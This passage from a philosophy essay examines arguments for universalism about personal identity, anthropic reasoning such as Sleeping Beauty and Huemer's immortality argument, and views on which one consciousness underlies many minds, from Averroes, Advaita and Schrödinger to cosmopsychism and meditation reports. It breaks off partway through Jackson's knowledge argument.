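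Edralis suspects that the dispute is largely verbal. Parfit is writing about human beings with their memories and personalities, and Kolak about the bare subject to which the memories appear. This is partly right, but a substantive question remains about whether any such subject exists over and above the human being and the experiences. Parfit thought not. If one does exist, his solution is harder to accept. McGinn, in *Subjects and Persons*, observes that survival without identity is harder to understand for a bare subject than for a person, whose projects and traits could carry on in someone else. So universalism becomes somewhat more plausible if one already believes in bare subjects, but the puzzle cases do not require them.

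### What would follow for self-interest

Zuboff concludes that self-interest should extend to every conscious being. Ruth has the same reason to prevent a stranger's toothache as her own, because it will hurt her just as much. On this view, altruism is impossible because there is nobody else to be kind to, and retribution makes no sense because the criminal who is punished is the same subject as the victim. Zuboff adds that individual rights rest on a mistaken distinction between persons. He holds that hurting one person to spare five is no different from having a tooth out to avoid worse pain later, so nobody could object that the one gets nothing in return. But he says the single subject should still show some concern for people's individual ambitions, since the illusion of being separate affects their happiness so much.

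He also thinks that death, as the end of a subject, is an illusion. The Nautilus essay notes, however, that someone who is everyone will undergo every horror that any creature ever undergoes and is, in a sense, alone.

Besides universalism, these conclusions assume that identity is what matters. If Parfit is right that it isn't, then Ruth could be the same subject as a stranger and still have no special reason to dread his toothache. Parfit thought his own view also brought people closer together, though it left them distinct. He argued that if what unites the parts of one life is less deep than we suppose, so is what separates one life from another. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that after he changed his mind the walls disappeared. He still saw a difference between his life and other people's, but a smaller one.

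## The argument from the improbability of one's own existence

In the argument for universalism that he regards as decisive, Zuboff starts from the fact that you exist and asks how likely that was. The argument does not involve exchanged or divided brains.

In *Finding Myself*, Arnold Zuboff imagines that you wake up and learn that the organisers of a game have played one of two versions with you. In the hard game, they assigned you a list of a thousand words, each "heads" or "tails", and tossed a fair coin a thousand times. They would have let you sleep for ever unless every toss matched your list. In the easy game, they assigned you no list and would have woken you however the coin landed. You had about 1 chance in 10³⁰¹ of waking in the hard game and were certain to wake in the easy one, so you should be almost sure that they played the easy one.

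Zuboff thinks that your existence would be very improbable on the ordinary view of persons. About 200 million sperm cells compete in a human conception, and on this view, if a different one had reached the egg, your parents would have had another child instead of you. The same is true of the conceptions of all your ancestors. On universalism, you would have existed whichever sperm cells had won, because any conscious being would have been you. Zuboff therefore thinks you should infer from your existence that universalism is true.

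### The calculation

Three conceptions, yours and your parents', are enough to show the size of the effect. If one sperm cell in 200 million had to win each time, the chance that all three did was 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. Let O be the ordinary view, U universalism, and E the evidence that you exist. The probability of the evidence on each view is then:

P(E | O) = 1 / (8 × 10²⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁻²⁵

P(E | U) = 1

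By Bayes' theorem, the probability of O given the evidence is its prior probability times P(E | O), divided by the total probability of the evidence. If both views start with a probability of a half, the result is:

P(O | E) = (0.5 × 1.25 × 10⁻²⁵) / (0.5 × 1.25 × 10⁻²⁵ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻²⁵

The posterior probability of universalism is the remainder, which is almost 1. Dividing by 1 in Bayes' theorem because you are certain that you exist would be a mistake, since the two posterior probabilities would then add up to only about a half. The prior probabilities make little difference. Even someone who initially gave universalism one chance in a trillion would end up thinking it about eight trillion times as likely as the ordinary view.

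The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on four assumptions:

1. If the ordinary view is true, I exist only because one particular sperm cell won in each of these conceptions.
2. If universalism is true, I was certain to exist, because there would have been some conscious being and it would have been me.
3. My existence is something that might not have been so, and I can use it as evidence.
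4. No third view makes my existence as likely as universalism does.

### Whether anyone was in the lottery

Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, and nobody concludes that the dealer cheated. Zuboff accepts this, but he argues that there is a coincidence when two independent ways of picking something out agree, as when a roulette ball lands on the number a player has bet on. If I am introduced to a lottery winner because she won, her winning is no coincidence for me, but it is one for her, because she would have been following her own ticket whether or not it won. In the same way, he thinks, your birth is a coincidence for you but not for me, since I could only have met whichever child your parents had.

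Zuboff illustrates this with a version of the game set in an enormous hotel with a sleeper in every room. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a set pattern. (He means the odds to equal those for three conceptions, which would take 83 tosses.) A sleeper who wakes can infer that the organisers played the easy game and woke everyone. A visitor cannot infer which game they played if they would have shown him a waking sleeper in either case. If he overhears the sleeper's reasoning, he can endorse it but cannot draw the conclusion himself.

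A universalist could not draw the sleeper's inference either, since a single universal subject would wake up in both games. Zuboff says that it would still be wise to bet on the easy game, because one would then be right in more of one's experience. His argument is still consistent, because he uses the sleeper's inference only to show that the ordinary view is improbable on its own terms.

A more serious difficulty is that the sleepers and lottery players exist before the draw, whereas on the ordinary view you did not exist before your conception. It is therefore hard to see how you could have been yourself "win or lose", as Zuboff puts it, if you would never have existed had a different sperm cell won.

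In *Existential Bias*, Hansen (2023) defends treating one's own existence as evidence. He thinks it implausible that Nature assigns souls to possible bodies by lottery, but argues that we should reason as if it did. Otherwise, we would each treat our own existence as guaranteed, which we would not do for anyone else's. He also imagines a perfectly rational being who exists necessarily and is sure to learn that you exist if you do. Before learning this, the being should think your existence more likely on theories that predict more people. Learning that you exist should therefore make it more confident in those theories, and Hansen thinks you would be wise to adopt its opinions.

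This is a reasonable defence of the third assumption, but it may not help Zuboff. If your name is Joe, Hansen's being learns that Joe exists, and universalism makes Joe's birth no more likely than the ordinary view does.

### "I exist" and "Joe exists"

Critics can reply that universalism and the ordinary view agree about which human beings exist and which sperm cells fertilized an egg, and disagree only about whether those human beings' experiences belong to one subject or many. So the probability that Joe exists is the same on both views. If each view starts with a probability of one half, learning that Joe exists doesn't change it.

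A universalist will answer that this objection takes Joe's existence for granted. Likewise, a sleeper who assumed from the start that the coins matched his list could not tell the two games apart. The fact to be explained is that *I* exist. On the ordinary view, this required Joe in particular to exist, but on universalism the existence of any conscious being would have been enough.

The answer is right that "I exist" and "Joe exists" may have different probabilities. But the critics need not take Joe's existence for granted, since they can put its probability at 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ on both views. Joe also knows that he has Joe's genes and remembers Joe's childhood, and he should use all of his evidence. Universalism makes it certain that he would exist as someone, but the chance that there would be a Joe for him to be was still 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. So "I am Joe" seems as improbable on universalism as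 "I exist" is on the other view.

Zuboff regards being Joe as incidental to one's existence, like wearing certain clothes, but incidental facts can still be evidence. To restore the imbalance, he has to say that the ordinary view involves the further luck of being Joe and not one of the countless possible people who never existed. Whether this counts as luck depends on whether I should think of myself as a sample from possible people or only from actual ones.

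### Sleeping Beauty and two ways of sampling

The usual test case for this choice is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, credits Zuboff with an earlier version, though Adam Elga's is better known. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, then give her a drug that makes her forget the day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

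Halfers say Beauty should give heads a probability of a half, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders say a third. Elga argues for a third by considering what Beauty should think if she learned more. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of a half, since the experimenters could put off tossing the coin until that afternoon. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are equally likely, and each has a probability of a third.

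Standard halfers have to say that once Beauty knows it is Monday, heads is twice as likely as tails, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Double halfers avoid this by keeping the probability of heads at a half, but Barlow points out that they have to redefine conditional probability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two general rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random one of the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour theories with more observers, as if you had been drawn from all possible observers. Barlow notes that the first rule tends to give halfer answers and the second thirder answers.

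Both rules have awkward results. Suppose there are equal chances that one trillion or two trillion people will ever live. If you think of yourself as a random actual person, learning that you are among the first trillion raises the probability of the smaller total to two thirds. This is a simple form of the Doomsday argument, which gives people reason to expect an early end to humanity from their place in the order of births alone.

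The self-indication assumption avoids this result. Your existence first raises the probability of the larger total to two thirds, and learning your place among the births brings it back to a half. But suppose physicists are divided between a theory that predicts a trillion trillion people and one that predicts a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts the assumption can conclude, without any experiment, that the second theory is a trillion times as likely. Bostrom called this person the presumptuous philosopher. Hansen accepts the philosopher's conclusion and says it would be more presumptuous to assume that one's own existence was specially privileged. Barlow counts the case as a difficulty for thirders, since similar reasoning leads to complete certainty that the universe is infinite.

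To see what the two rules imply about universalism, suppose that a couple will have one child, who will be Ann or Ben depending on which of two sperm cells wins. They have Ann, who wonders whether she would have existed if the other cell had won. If she thinks of herself as drawn from actual people, she will conclude that she was bound to be whichever child they had. Her chance of finding herself to be Ann was then a half whether or not universalism is true, so she learns nothing about universalism from being Ann.

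If Ann thinks of herself as drawn from possible people, she had a half chance of being the possible child Ann, and that child had a half chance of being born. On the ordinary view, her chance of existing as Ann was therefore a quarter. Zuboff can say that on universalism she would have existed as whichever possible child was born, so her chance of existing as Ann was a half. This makes universalism twice as likely as the ordinary view. With 200 million sperm cells in each of three conceptions, the factor is 8 × 10²⁴, as in his original calculation.

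So Zuboff has to sample from possible people, but the usual rule for doing so does not give him this result. As Hansen states it, the rule multiplies each theory's prior probability by a factor proportional to the number of people the theory predicts. The ordinary view and universalism predict the same number of human beings, so counting them favours neither view. If we count subjects instead, the ordinary view predicts billions and universalism predicts one, so the rule strongly favours the ordinary view.

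Zuboff's result depends on the further claim that if anyone exists, I do. Hansen objects to a similar claim in Darren Bradley's work on whether our existence is evidence of many universes, because it seems to give one's own soul priority over others in coming to exist. Universalists can fairly reply that on their view everyone has the same priority. This explains why my existence is certain if universalism is true, but not why the ordinary view should treat me as having been entered in a lottery before I existed.

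### Other ways to win the easy game

Even if we accept the comparison between existing and winning a lottery, universalism has a rival that also makes my existence certain. On this view, every possible person exists somewhere, and I am a different subject from everyone else. If this view, universalism and the ordinary view with a smaller universe start with equal probabilities, the first two each have a probability of about a half once I take my existence into account.

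Zuboff points out that a very large universe would not be enough to make Joe's existence probable on the ordinary view. On that view, a person depends on particular matter as well as on a pattern, so an exact duplicate of Joe in a distant galaxy would not be Joe. But on Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, and every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch. If quantum events helped to decide which sperm fertilised the egg, each could have done so in some branch, and the ordinary view could make Joe's existence practically certain. Hansen finds that one's own existence favours Everett's interpretation. In his simple case, with two outcomes and equal prior probabilities, the probability of the interpretation rises from a half to two thirds.

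The ordinary view holds that there are many subjects who each live one life, which does not require that Joe could only have come from one sperm cell. Zuboff himself thinks that Joe would still have existed with one gene changed. But even if one sperm cell in every thousand would have produced Joe, the chance for three conceptions would be only 1 in a billion, and including earlier ancestors would reduce it further. A believer in souls could drop the condition altogether by saying that each soul was certain to receive some body. This is hardly possible for those who think that people are human animals, so for them the first assumption is fairly secure.

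### Huemer's argument for repeated lives

Huemer, in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, uses similar reasoning to support a different conclusion, that each person lives infinitely many times. He distinguishes Restrictive theories of persons, on which you can live only once, from Permissive ones, on which you live again whenever the right conditions recur. The conditions might be a certain kind of brain, for example, or whatever causes your soul to enter a body. His argument runs as follows:

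1. The past is infinite.
2. If you could live only once, you were no more likely to live in this century than in any earlier one.
3. So if you could live only once, the probability of your living in this century was zero.
4. You are alive in this century.
5. So you can live more than once.

The third step follows because any greater probability would add up to more than 100 per cent over past centuries. A chance of 1 per cent per century, for instance, would total 200 per cent over two hundred centuries. Huemer adds that if the future is also infinite, the conditions for your existence will probably recur infinitely often.

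He argues that you should use the most specific evidence you have. If you toss a coin and get ten heads in a row, you have no reason to think that many other coins are being tossed somewhere. Other tosses would make it more likely that some coin landed heads ten times, but not that this one did. Likewise, your evidence is that *you* are alive *now*, not merely that someone is alive at some time. Zuboff needs the same principle, since on either view it was practically certain that someone would exist.

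Huemer also considers the objection that any century would have been equally surprising. He replies that we should compare how probable the same observation is on different theories, not how probable different observations are on one theory. This is a good reply, and it also answers those who dismiss Zuboff's argument by pointing out that every order of a pack of cards is improbable.

Täljedal (2020) objects in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality* that Huemer treats an infinitely small probability as if it were zero. This does little to weaken Huemer's argument because, as Jäger (2021) points out in *Immortal Beauty*, if your existence had an infinitely small probability on one theory and an ordinary probability on the other, you would still be left almost certain of the second.

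Jäger thinks the argument fails because it leaves out part of the evidence. He imagines a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which either one or ten are winners. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and announces that it is number 34. Ticket 34 was ten times as likely to win if there were ten winners. But if it was one of ten winners, the organiser had only a one in ten chance of picking it, whereas if it was the only winner, he was certain to pick it. The probability that he would announce 34 is therefore 1 in 100 either way, so the announcement is no evidence about the number of winners.

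The same reasoning applies to the number of lives you have. Suppose there are a hundred centuries and you have a life in either one or ten of them. You are ten times as likely to have a life in this century if you have ten lives, but then there is only a one in ten chance that the life in this century is the one you are now living. The two effects cancel out. Something similar happened when Joe took account of being Joe as well as of existing.

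This does not refute every argument from existence to reincarnation. Jäger describes a case in which God tosses a coin and gives Beauty one life if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. A thirder about the original problem should give heads a probability of 1/(*m* + 1) if Beauty would wake once after heads and *m* times after tails. This approaches zero as *m* grows, so by the same reasoning Beauty should be certain that she will live again when she learns the set-up. A thirder who finds this absurd has some reason to reconsider the original answer.

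In *Existence is not Evidence for Immortality*, McCutcheon (2020) argues that Huemer misdescribes the evidence. He argues that the thought "I exist now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so it has a probability of 1 on any theory that predicts observers and cannot favour one such theory over another. This would also rule out Zuboff's argument. Huemer replies that your existence is plainly evidence that your parents were not infertile, even though you never doubted that you existed.

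McCutcheon answers that "my parents were infertile" is a claim about people picked out by their relation to me. Nobody could truly think it of their own biological parents, however common infertility is. Theories of persons mention nobody in particular, so he thinks that existing does not select among them in the same way. McCutcheon acknowledges that Bostrom found it hard to see why it should matter whether a theory or a coin toss determines how many observers there are. If it doesn't matter, McCutcheon has not shown that Huemer's comparison with infertility fails.

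### What your weight might tell you

In *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, Builes and Hare ask whether it matters which conscious being one turns out to be, rather than treating the mere fact that one exists as evidence. They consider three views together: that any collection of material things makes up a further thing, that people are material and have finitely many smallest parts, and that whether a thing is conscious depends only on how it is in itself.

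Together, these views imply that every person overlaps with an enormous number of other conscious beings. Barack Obama minus one skin cell, for instance, is a material thing. If that cell had never existed, this thing would have been Obama, and conscious. It is intrinsically the same now, so it must be conscious now. Adding one smallest part to a body doubles the number of things it contains, so a slightly heavier person should overlap with vastly more conscious beings than a lighter one.

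To show why this is relevant, they imagine that you are in either the West Prison or the East Prison and don't know which. You think the West Prison is equally likely to hold 99 per cent of the prisoners or half of them. If you discover you are in the West Prison, you should become about two thirds confident that it holds 99 per cent. If you discover you are in the East Prison, your confidence in that should fall to about 2 per cent.

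One of the two authors is about 20 kilograms heavier than the other. If both start out thinking the combined view is as likely to be true as false, and compare only the beings near the two of them, the heavier one should become about two thirds confident that it is true and the lighter one almost certain that it is false. But if the view is true, almost all the conscious beings that overlap with people belong to the heaviest person on Earth, and a blue whale contains far more. Since neither author is part of a whale, they and everyone else should be almost certain that the view is false.

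Builes and Hare both reject this result, but they dispute different steps. The heavier author thinks that beings with exactly the same objects of awareness should not count separately when one wonders who one is, so there are only two possibilities, being near one author or near the other. The lighter author holds that learning who or where one is should never change one's opinion about how the world is in general. Critics of this principle can point to the prisons, where discovering which prison you are in does seem to be evidence about where the prisoners are. If the principle is right and also covers learning that one exists, it rules out Zuboff's argument, because universalism is a general claim about subjects. Counting beings with the same awareness only once would not affect his argument, since the possible children of your ancestors would have had different experiences.

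## The view that one consciousness underlies many minds

Universalists think that everyone is one subject, without positing anything beyond brains, bodies and experiences. Zuboff, for example, thinks this because all experiences have the same property, immediacy. An older family of views holds that there is also a single intellect or consciousness that all minds share or arise from. Neither kind of view entails the other. Averroes, for instance, believed that people share an intellect but are still different people with their own pains.

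### One intellect for all human beings

Averroes (Ibn Rushd, 1126–1198), an Andalusian philosopher and judge, wrote three commentaries on Aristotle's *On the Soul*. Aristotle's followers distinguished two intellects to explain how people get from seeing horses to understanding what a horse is. The agent intellect draws the general idea out of the images of particular horses in the imagination. The material intellect, which is not made of matter, receives the idea. Many earlier commentators thought all humans share one agent intellect. Averroes eventually concluded that they share one material intellect as well.

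Taylor (2012), in *Themistius and the Development of Averroes' Noetics*, shows that this was a change of mind. In the first two commentaries, each person has a material intellect of his or her own. While preparing the third, Averroes went back to the Greek commentator Themistius, who had argued that people could not understand one another unless they all shared one intellect. Averroes turned this into an argument that Stephen Ogden, in *Averroes's Unity Argument Against Multiple Intellects*, regards as his most important one:

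1. A teacher and a student who both understand what a horse is understand the same thing.
2. If each had a separate intellect, there would be two things understood, which were the same only in kind.
3. Something common to both would have to make them the same in kind, and it would be a further thing understood.
4. That further thing would have to exist in an intellect too, so there would now be three things needing something in common, and so on without end.
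5. So there is only one thing understood, and it exists in one intellect.

The third premise is the weak one, as in Tye's regress about phenomenal unity. Two copies of a novel are copies of the same novel without needing a third copy to make them so. According to *Averroes on Intellect*, a review of Ogden's 2022 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ogden thinks Averroes's opponents could similarly answer that the two thoughts share an essence. He doubts this would have satisfied Averroes, who wanted the teacher and the student to have literally the same concept.

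If everyone shares one intellect, it is puzzling that one person can learn what a triangle is while another remains ignorant. Averroes answered that an act of understanding depends on both the shared intellect, where the idea exists, and images in a particular person's imagination, which give the idea its content. Someone who has never formed the right images therefore has no connection with the idea.

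Thomas Aquinas, in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* (1270), replied that a separate intellect would leave no individual person understanding anything. He thought it evident that "this singular man understands", since otherwise we would never have begun to ask about the intellect, and he held that whatever does something does it through a power of its own. He compared Averroes's thinker with a coloured wall. When an animal looks at the wall, the wall's colour is in some sense present in the animal's sight, but that does not make the wall see. Similarly, if my images supply the content of what a separate intellect understands, then the intellect understands my images and I understand nothing. Saying that the intellect moves me as a sailor moves a boat would not help, because the sailor's thoughts do not belong to the boat. Aquinas added that anyone who accepted that individuals understand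 nothing was unworthy to take part in the debate.

Scholars still dispute whether Averroes can answer Aquinas. Taylor (1999), in *Averroes' Epistemology and its Critique by Aquinas*, reports that Bernardo Carlos Bazán thought Aquinas had won on this point, and that Deborah Black later showed Bazán's analysis to be unsound. In passages that Taylor has translated under the title *Agent Intellect and Material Intellect are 'in the soul'*, Averroes describes the agent and material intellects as parts of the intellect "in the soul". Taylor takes this to mean that they operate within each person and make that person a thinker. Ogden doubts that they are in the soul in the sense Aquinas required. He reads Averroes as holding that individuals do not, strictly speaking, understand, although they can start an act of understanding at will and be conscious of it.

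Aquinas starts from first-person evidence that supports less than he concluded from it. Each of us finds that understanding occurs and that we can call on it at will. A person would find the same if their understanding took place in a shared intellect, as long as they could start it and were conscious of the result. To refute Averroes, Aquinas also needs the principle that a thing acts only through a power of its own, which nobody learns by introspection. But the principle is plausible, and Ogden thinks Averroes probably accepted it.

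Averroes's argument does not extend easily from intellect to consciousness in general. It relies on the fact that teachers and students can share a concept, and nothing comparable suggests that two people can share a single ache. Averroes himself thought that sensation and imagination belong to individuals and perish with their bodies.

### The witness in Advaita Vedanta

Advaita Vedanta, the non-dualist school of Indian philosophy whose best-known teacher is Shankara (around the eighth century), does make the claim about consciousness. Its followers hold that the self in each person is a pure awareness, the witness, and that this awareness is identical with brahman, the one reality underlying everything. They rely on the authority of the Upanishads, ancient Indian scriptures, but they also offer reasons, which run roughly as follows:

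1. Whatever is aware of an object is distinct from that object.
2. I am aware of my body, my sensations, my thoughts and even my sense of being a particular person.
3. So the awareness that witnesses these things is none of them.
4. Only such things distinguish one person from another.
5. So nothing distinguishes the witness in me from the witness in you, and there is only one.

Advaitins traditionally compare consciousness to the space inside clay jars. There is one space, which the jars only appear to divide. Advaitins explain in a similar way why Ruth does not feel her sister's pains: pains belong to the mind, which corresponds to the jar, and Ruth and her sister have different minds.

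The followers of Samkhya, a rival Indian school, accepted most of this. They also distinguished a pure witness from the body and mind, and practised meditation to separate the two. But they concluded that there are many witnesses, partly because people are born, die and act at different times. An Advaitin can reply that births and actions belong to bodies and minds. This answers the objection but does not establish that there is only one witness, since there could be many that are exactly alike. The comparison with jars assumes what it should prove, that consciousness continues from one mind to the next as we already know space does from one jar to the next.

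The first premise is also doubtful. A person can look at her own hand or think about her own thinking, so being aware of something does not show that one is distinct from it. Advaitins reply that even then some awareness remains that is not an object. Many Buddhists agreed that no object of awareness is the self, but concluded that there is no lasting witness.

### Schrödinger's arithmetical paradox

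Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, adopted the Advaita view from reading the Upanishads. In *Remarks on Schrödinger's Concept of Consciousness*, Havel finds that he stated it in much the same terms from 1925 until shortly before his death in 1961. His version is close to universalism, but he described people as aspects of one consciousness.

In *Mind and Matter*, Schrödinger begins with what he calls the arithmetical paradox, that there seem to be many conscious minds but they construct only one world from their experiences. He sees two ways out. One is Leibniz's theory that each mind is a world to itself and all agree through a harmony arranged in advance, which Schrödinger finds fearful. The other is that there is only one mind. He supports this second view with what he calls an empirical fact, that "consciousness is never experienced in the plural, only in the singular".

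He then looked for situations in which several consciousnesses ought to appear if they could. The personalities of a patient with a split personality, he wrote, take turns and never appear together. In a dream, one sleeper controls all the characters but is only one of them, and may wait anxiously for another to reply. His most detailed case comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington. A lamp that flashes fast enough, say 60 times a second, looks steady. If signals from both eyes went to the same place in the brain, sending 30 flashes a second to each eye alternately should work just as well, as two people pressing separate buttons can ring the same bell. But the light still flickers, and it looks steady only when each eye receives 60 flashes a second. Sherrington concluded that each eye has something like a brain of its own and that the two perceptions come together only in the mind,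 yet the viewer sees one scene.

These cases support at most the claim that each person's mind is unified, and even that support is now weaker. Schrödinger wrote before Sperry's experiments with split-brain patients, and therapists have since described patients who report that two personalities are present at once. The argument also needs a further step from the unity of each mind to the existence of only one mind. Nobody experiences consciousness in the plural, but we would expect that even if there were eight billion minds, each with only its own experiences.

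An obvious third solution to the paradox is that many minds perceive a world that exists independently of them. Schrödinger rejected this because he thought the world simply is the picture that minds construct. Anyone who disagrees will find no paradox in many pictures of one thing. He conceded that he was "talking religion, not science", though he thought science supported this religion. In *My View of the World* he admitted that his view cannot be logically deduced, but added that the same is true of the belief in an external world.

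### A conscious universe

Some contemporary philosophers defend a related view, cosmopsychism, without appealing to scripture. They hold that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing and that the consciousness of people and animals derives from it. Because they start with the whole, they avoid the combination problem that panpsychists face. Some find encouragement in physics, because the state of two entangled particles together is not fixed by the state of each taken alone, which suggests that wholes may be more basic than their parts.

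But cosmopsychists then have to explain how one consciousness divides into many. Suppose that Ruth is wondering which carriage her sister is in, while her sister is looking at a sign that says "Coach C":

1. The universe has a single unified experience, which includes everything that Ruth and her sister experience.
2. It therefore includes the sister's knowledge that she is in coach C, together with Ruth's uncertainty.
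3. Uncertainty that one has together with the answer is no longer uncertainty.
4. So the universe's experience cannot include Ruth's uncertainty as she has it.

A cosmopsychist can reply that a whole may contain a question in one part and the answer in another, as a library does. Roelofs defends combination in a similar way, arguing that a whole need not lack what one of its parts lacks. But a library does not wonder or know anything. If the universe's uncertainty and knowledge are not phenomenally unified, then its experiences are disunified, and it is hard to see why we should call them one consciousness.

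Philip Goff holds that minds are aspects of the universe's experience. An experience of a shade of red has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, but these are not separate ingredients that could be assembled into the experience. In the same way, Ruth's mind might be an aspect of a larger whole that is more basic than she is. The comparison explains how one experience can include several things without being built from them. But there is nothing it is like to be a hue, so the comparison does not explain how an aspect of one subject's experience can itself be a subject, with a point of view that leaves out the rest.

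Itay Shani compares individual subjects to vortices in an ocean. A vortex consists entirely of the ocean's water, yet it has its own centre and movement and lasts for a time. The comparison illustrates well how one stuff can form many things, but it does not explain why experience should have boundaries, because water flows across the edge of a vortex and Ruth's sensations do not flow into her sister. Bernardo Kastrup tries to explain the boundaries through dissociation, suggesting that people are like the separate personalities of one universal mind. Dissociation at least involves minds, but it is as unclear with patients with dissociation as with split-brain patients whether there is one subject with divided experience or more than one subject. Kastrup's comparison therefore raises the same problem it was meant to solve.

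Dreams are also a tempting but limited model of one consciousness underlying many minds. Edralis reports Kolak's point that all the characters and scenery of a dream are in the dreamer's mind. But in Schrödinger's description, the dreamer sees the dream from one character's point of view. There is no reason to think that the other characters have points of view of their own.

Miri Albahari, who draws on Advaita, denies that the underlying consciousness is a subject or has any perspective, so it has no point of view that could conflict with Ruth's. This is probably the best way to avoid the contradiction, since it gives up the claim that the universe knows what Ruth is wondering about. But it leaves us with little idea what such a consciousness would be. If a subject is whatever has an experience, consciousness without a subject seems to be experience that nobody has. Albahari therefore relies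 heavily on people who say they have encountered it in meditation.

### Reports of pure awareness

Meditators in many traditions describe states in which thoughts, the sense of time and the sense of self fade while awareness remains. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators to learn what such states are like. Metzinger, a philosopher, emailed the survey link to committed meditators and asked them to pass it on, and further invitations followed on social media. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The participants' median age was 52, 77 per cent meditated regularly and 63 per cent answered in German. They each picked one experience of "pure awareness" that they remembered well and answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100.

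The researchers then grouped questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together. They settled on twelve groups, with names such as "Time, Effort and Desire", "Luminosity" and "Witness Consciousness", which together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. Participants gave the highest ratings to feelings of well-being and relaxation and the lowest to pain.

The question about "oneness or unity" was linked to questions about being awake and in the present moment, while the question about the boundary between oneself and one's surroundings dissolving was linked to emptiness and a missing sense of self. Both links were modest, at 0.32 and 0.36, where 1 is the strongest. Still, feeling at one with things and losing one's boundaries may be different experiences, although defenders of a single consciousness often cite them together.

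The ratings were imprecise. Participants rated a non-visual "radiance" twice, in response to almost identical questions, and only about half gave two answers within 10 points of each other. The sample was also selected, since people who had never had the experience did not answer the 92 questions. The questions came from contemplative literature and experienced practitioners, mostly in the Vipassana and Zen traditions, which were also the most common among the participants. One question was whether awareness had recognised itself as what had always been present in past experiences. A meditator might agree because this had happened, or because a teacher had taught her to describe the experience that way. Gamma and Metzinger use "awareness" for how the state feels, not for any underlying thing, and they do not present the answers as evidence about the nature of the universe.

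Metzinger has since published a book that draws on more than 500 of the participants' written descriptions, and Gamma and Metzinger (2024), in *Correction*, point other researchers to the full data and all the language versions of the questionnaire. *Validation of the Awareness Atlas* introduces a scale for how consciousness shows itself in daily life, from an individual focus to a universal one, which its developers found missing from earlier questionnaires. Other questionnaires assume the link between deep meditation and feelings of unity that a defender of one consciousness would want to discover. *Determining the depth of meditation through frontal alpha asymmetry* uses a questionnaire that Herald Piron developed in 2001, in which feeling "unity with everything" adds to the score for depth. If the deepest meditators on this scale report feeling unity, that is partly a result of how the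 scale defines depth.

### Does feeling boundless show that there are no boundaries?

Even if the reports are accurate and many meditators do experience no boundary between themselves and everything else, "experiencing no boundary" can mean either that they do not experience a boundary or that they experience the absence of one. Someone in a dark room does not see the walls, but she also does not see that there are no walls. Only the second kind of experience even seems to present the world as having no boundary, and a questionnaire can hardly distinguish the two.

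Even experiences of the second kind can mislead. Many participants presumably had no sense of time passing, yet a typical session lasted half an hour. Gamma and Metzinger also asked whether participants had felt that they no longer had to breathe, which would also be a false impression. The answers were weakly linked with those about the loss of boundaries.

A defender of one consciousness can answer that clocks and lungs provide an independent check on those experiences, while nothing outside experience could show where consciousness ends. This is a fair reply, so the feeling of boundlessness may be accurate. But the feeling is evidence for one consciousness only if it is more likely to occur if there is one consciousness than if there are many. The brain keeps track of where the body ends and which thoughts and movements are its own. If meditation reduces that activity, people will feel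 boundless in either case.

If a meditator had reached a consciousness common to everyone, one might expect her to know something of other people's experiences, such as a stranger's toothache. Advaitins explain that she doesn't because the witness, their term for this shared consciousness, has no contents of its own, and toothaches belong to individual minds. The explanation is consistent, but it leaves no observation that could distinguish their view from the view that each mind has its own consciousness.

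Schrödinger was impressed by how closely mystics separated by centuries and continents agreed, and he recommended Aldous Huxley's anthology of their writings. Their agreement is some evidence that they had similar experiences, but weaker evidence that their conclusions were true. Human brains are alike everywhere, which could explain the similar experiences, and followers of Samkhya and Advaita disagreed about whether there are many witnesses or only one, despite having much the same practice.

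The argument has some force against anyone who thinks people are separate subjects because they feel separate. If the brain also produces that feeling, and can stop producing it, then the ordinary sense of having a boundary is no better evidence than its absence. The case for many subjects has to rest on other grounds, such as the fact that Ruth's ache keeps her awake while her sister sleeps. Universalists and Advaitins also accept that fact, but they need an additional claim about a common subject or witness to explain why it doesn't count against them.

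## Whether having an experience reveals its nature

Some meditators conclude from a feeling of boundlessness that consciousness has no boundaries. They assume that attending to consciousness can show what it is. Descartes made a similar assumption when he found no parts in his mind and concluded that it had none. Applied to a single experience, the assumption amounts to revelation, the thesis that having an experience puts one in a position to know its essential nature. If Ruth can learn what an ache is just by having one, physicalists have a problem, because nothing about the ache seems to her like brain activity.

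### Acquaintance and the knowledge argument

Ruth knows the engineer who designed her train only as whoever designed it. Bertrand Russell called this knowledge by description, because it depends on knowing some truth about the person. She knows the ache in her knee more directly, by what Russell called acquaintance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* explains that being acquainted with something means being aware of it without inference and without relying on any knowledge of truths. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell thought he was acquainted with the colour, shape and hardness that make up a table's appearance, but knew the table itself only by description.

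Acquaintance seems to give people something that no description could. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, used this idea against physicalism. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From lectures on a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky affects the retina and leads someone to say "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees colours for herself. The knowledge argument, as philosophers call it, runs roughly as follows:

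1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing colours.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns a new fact, namely what seeing red is like.
3. If physicalism were true, anyone who knew all the physical facts could work out the rest.
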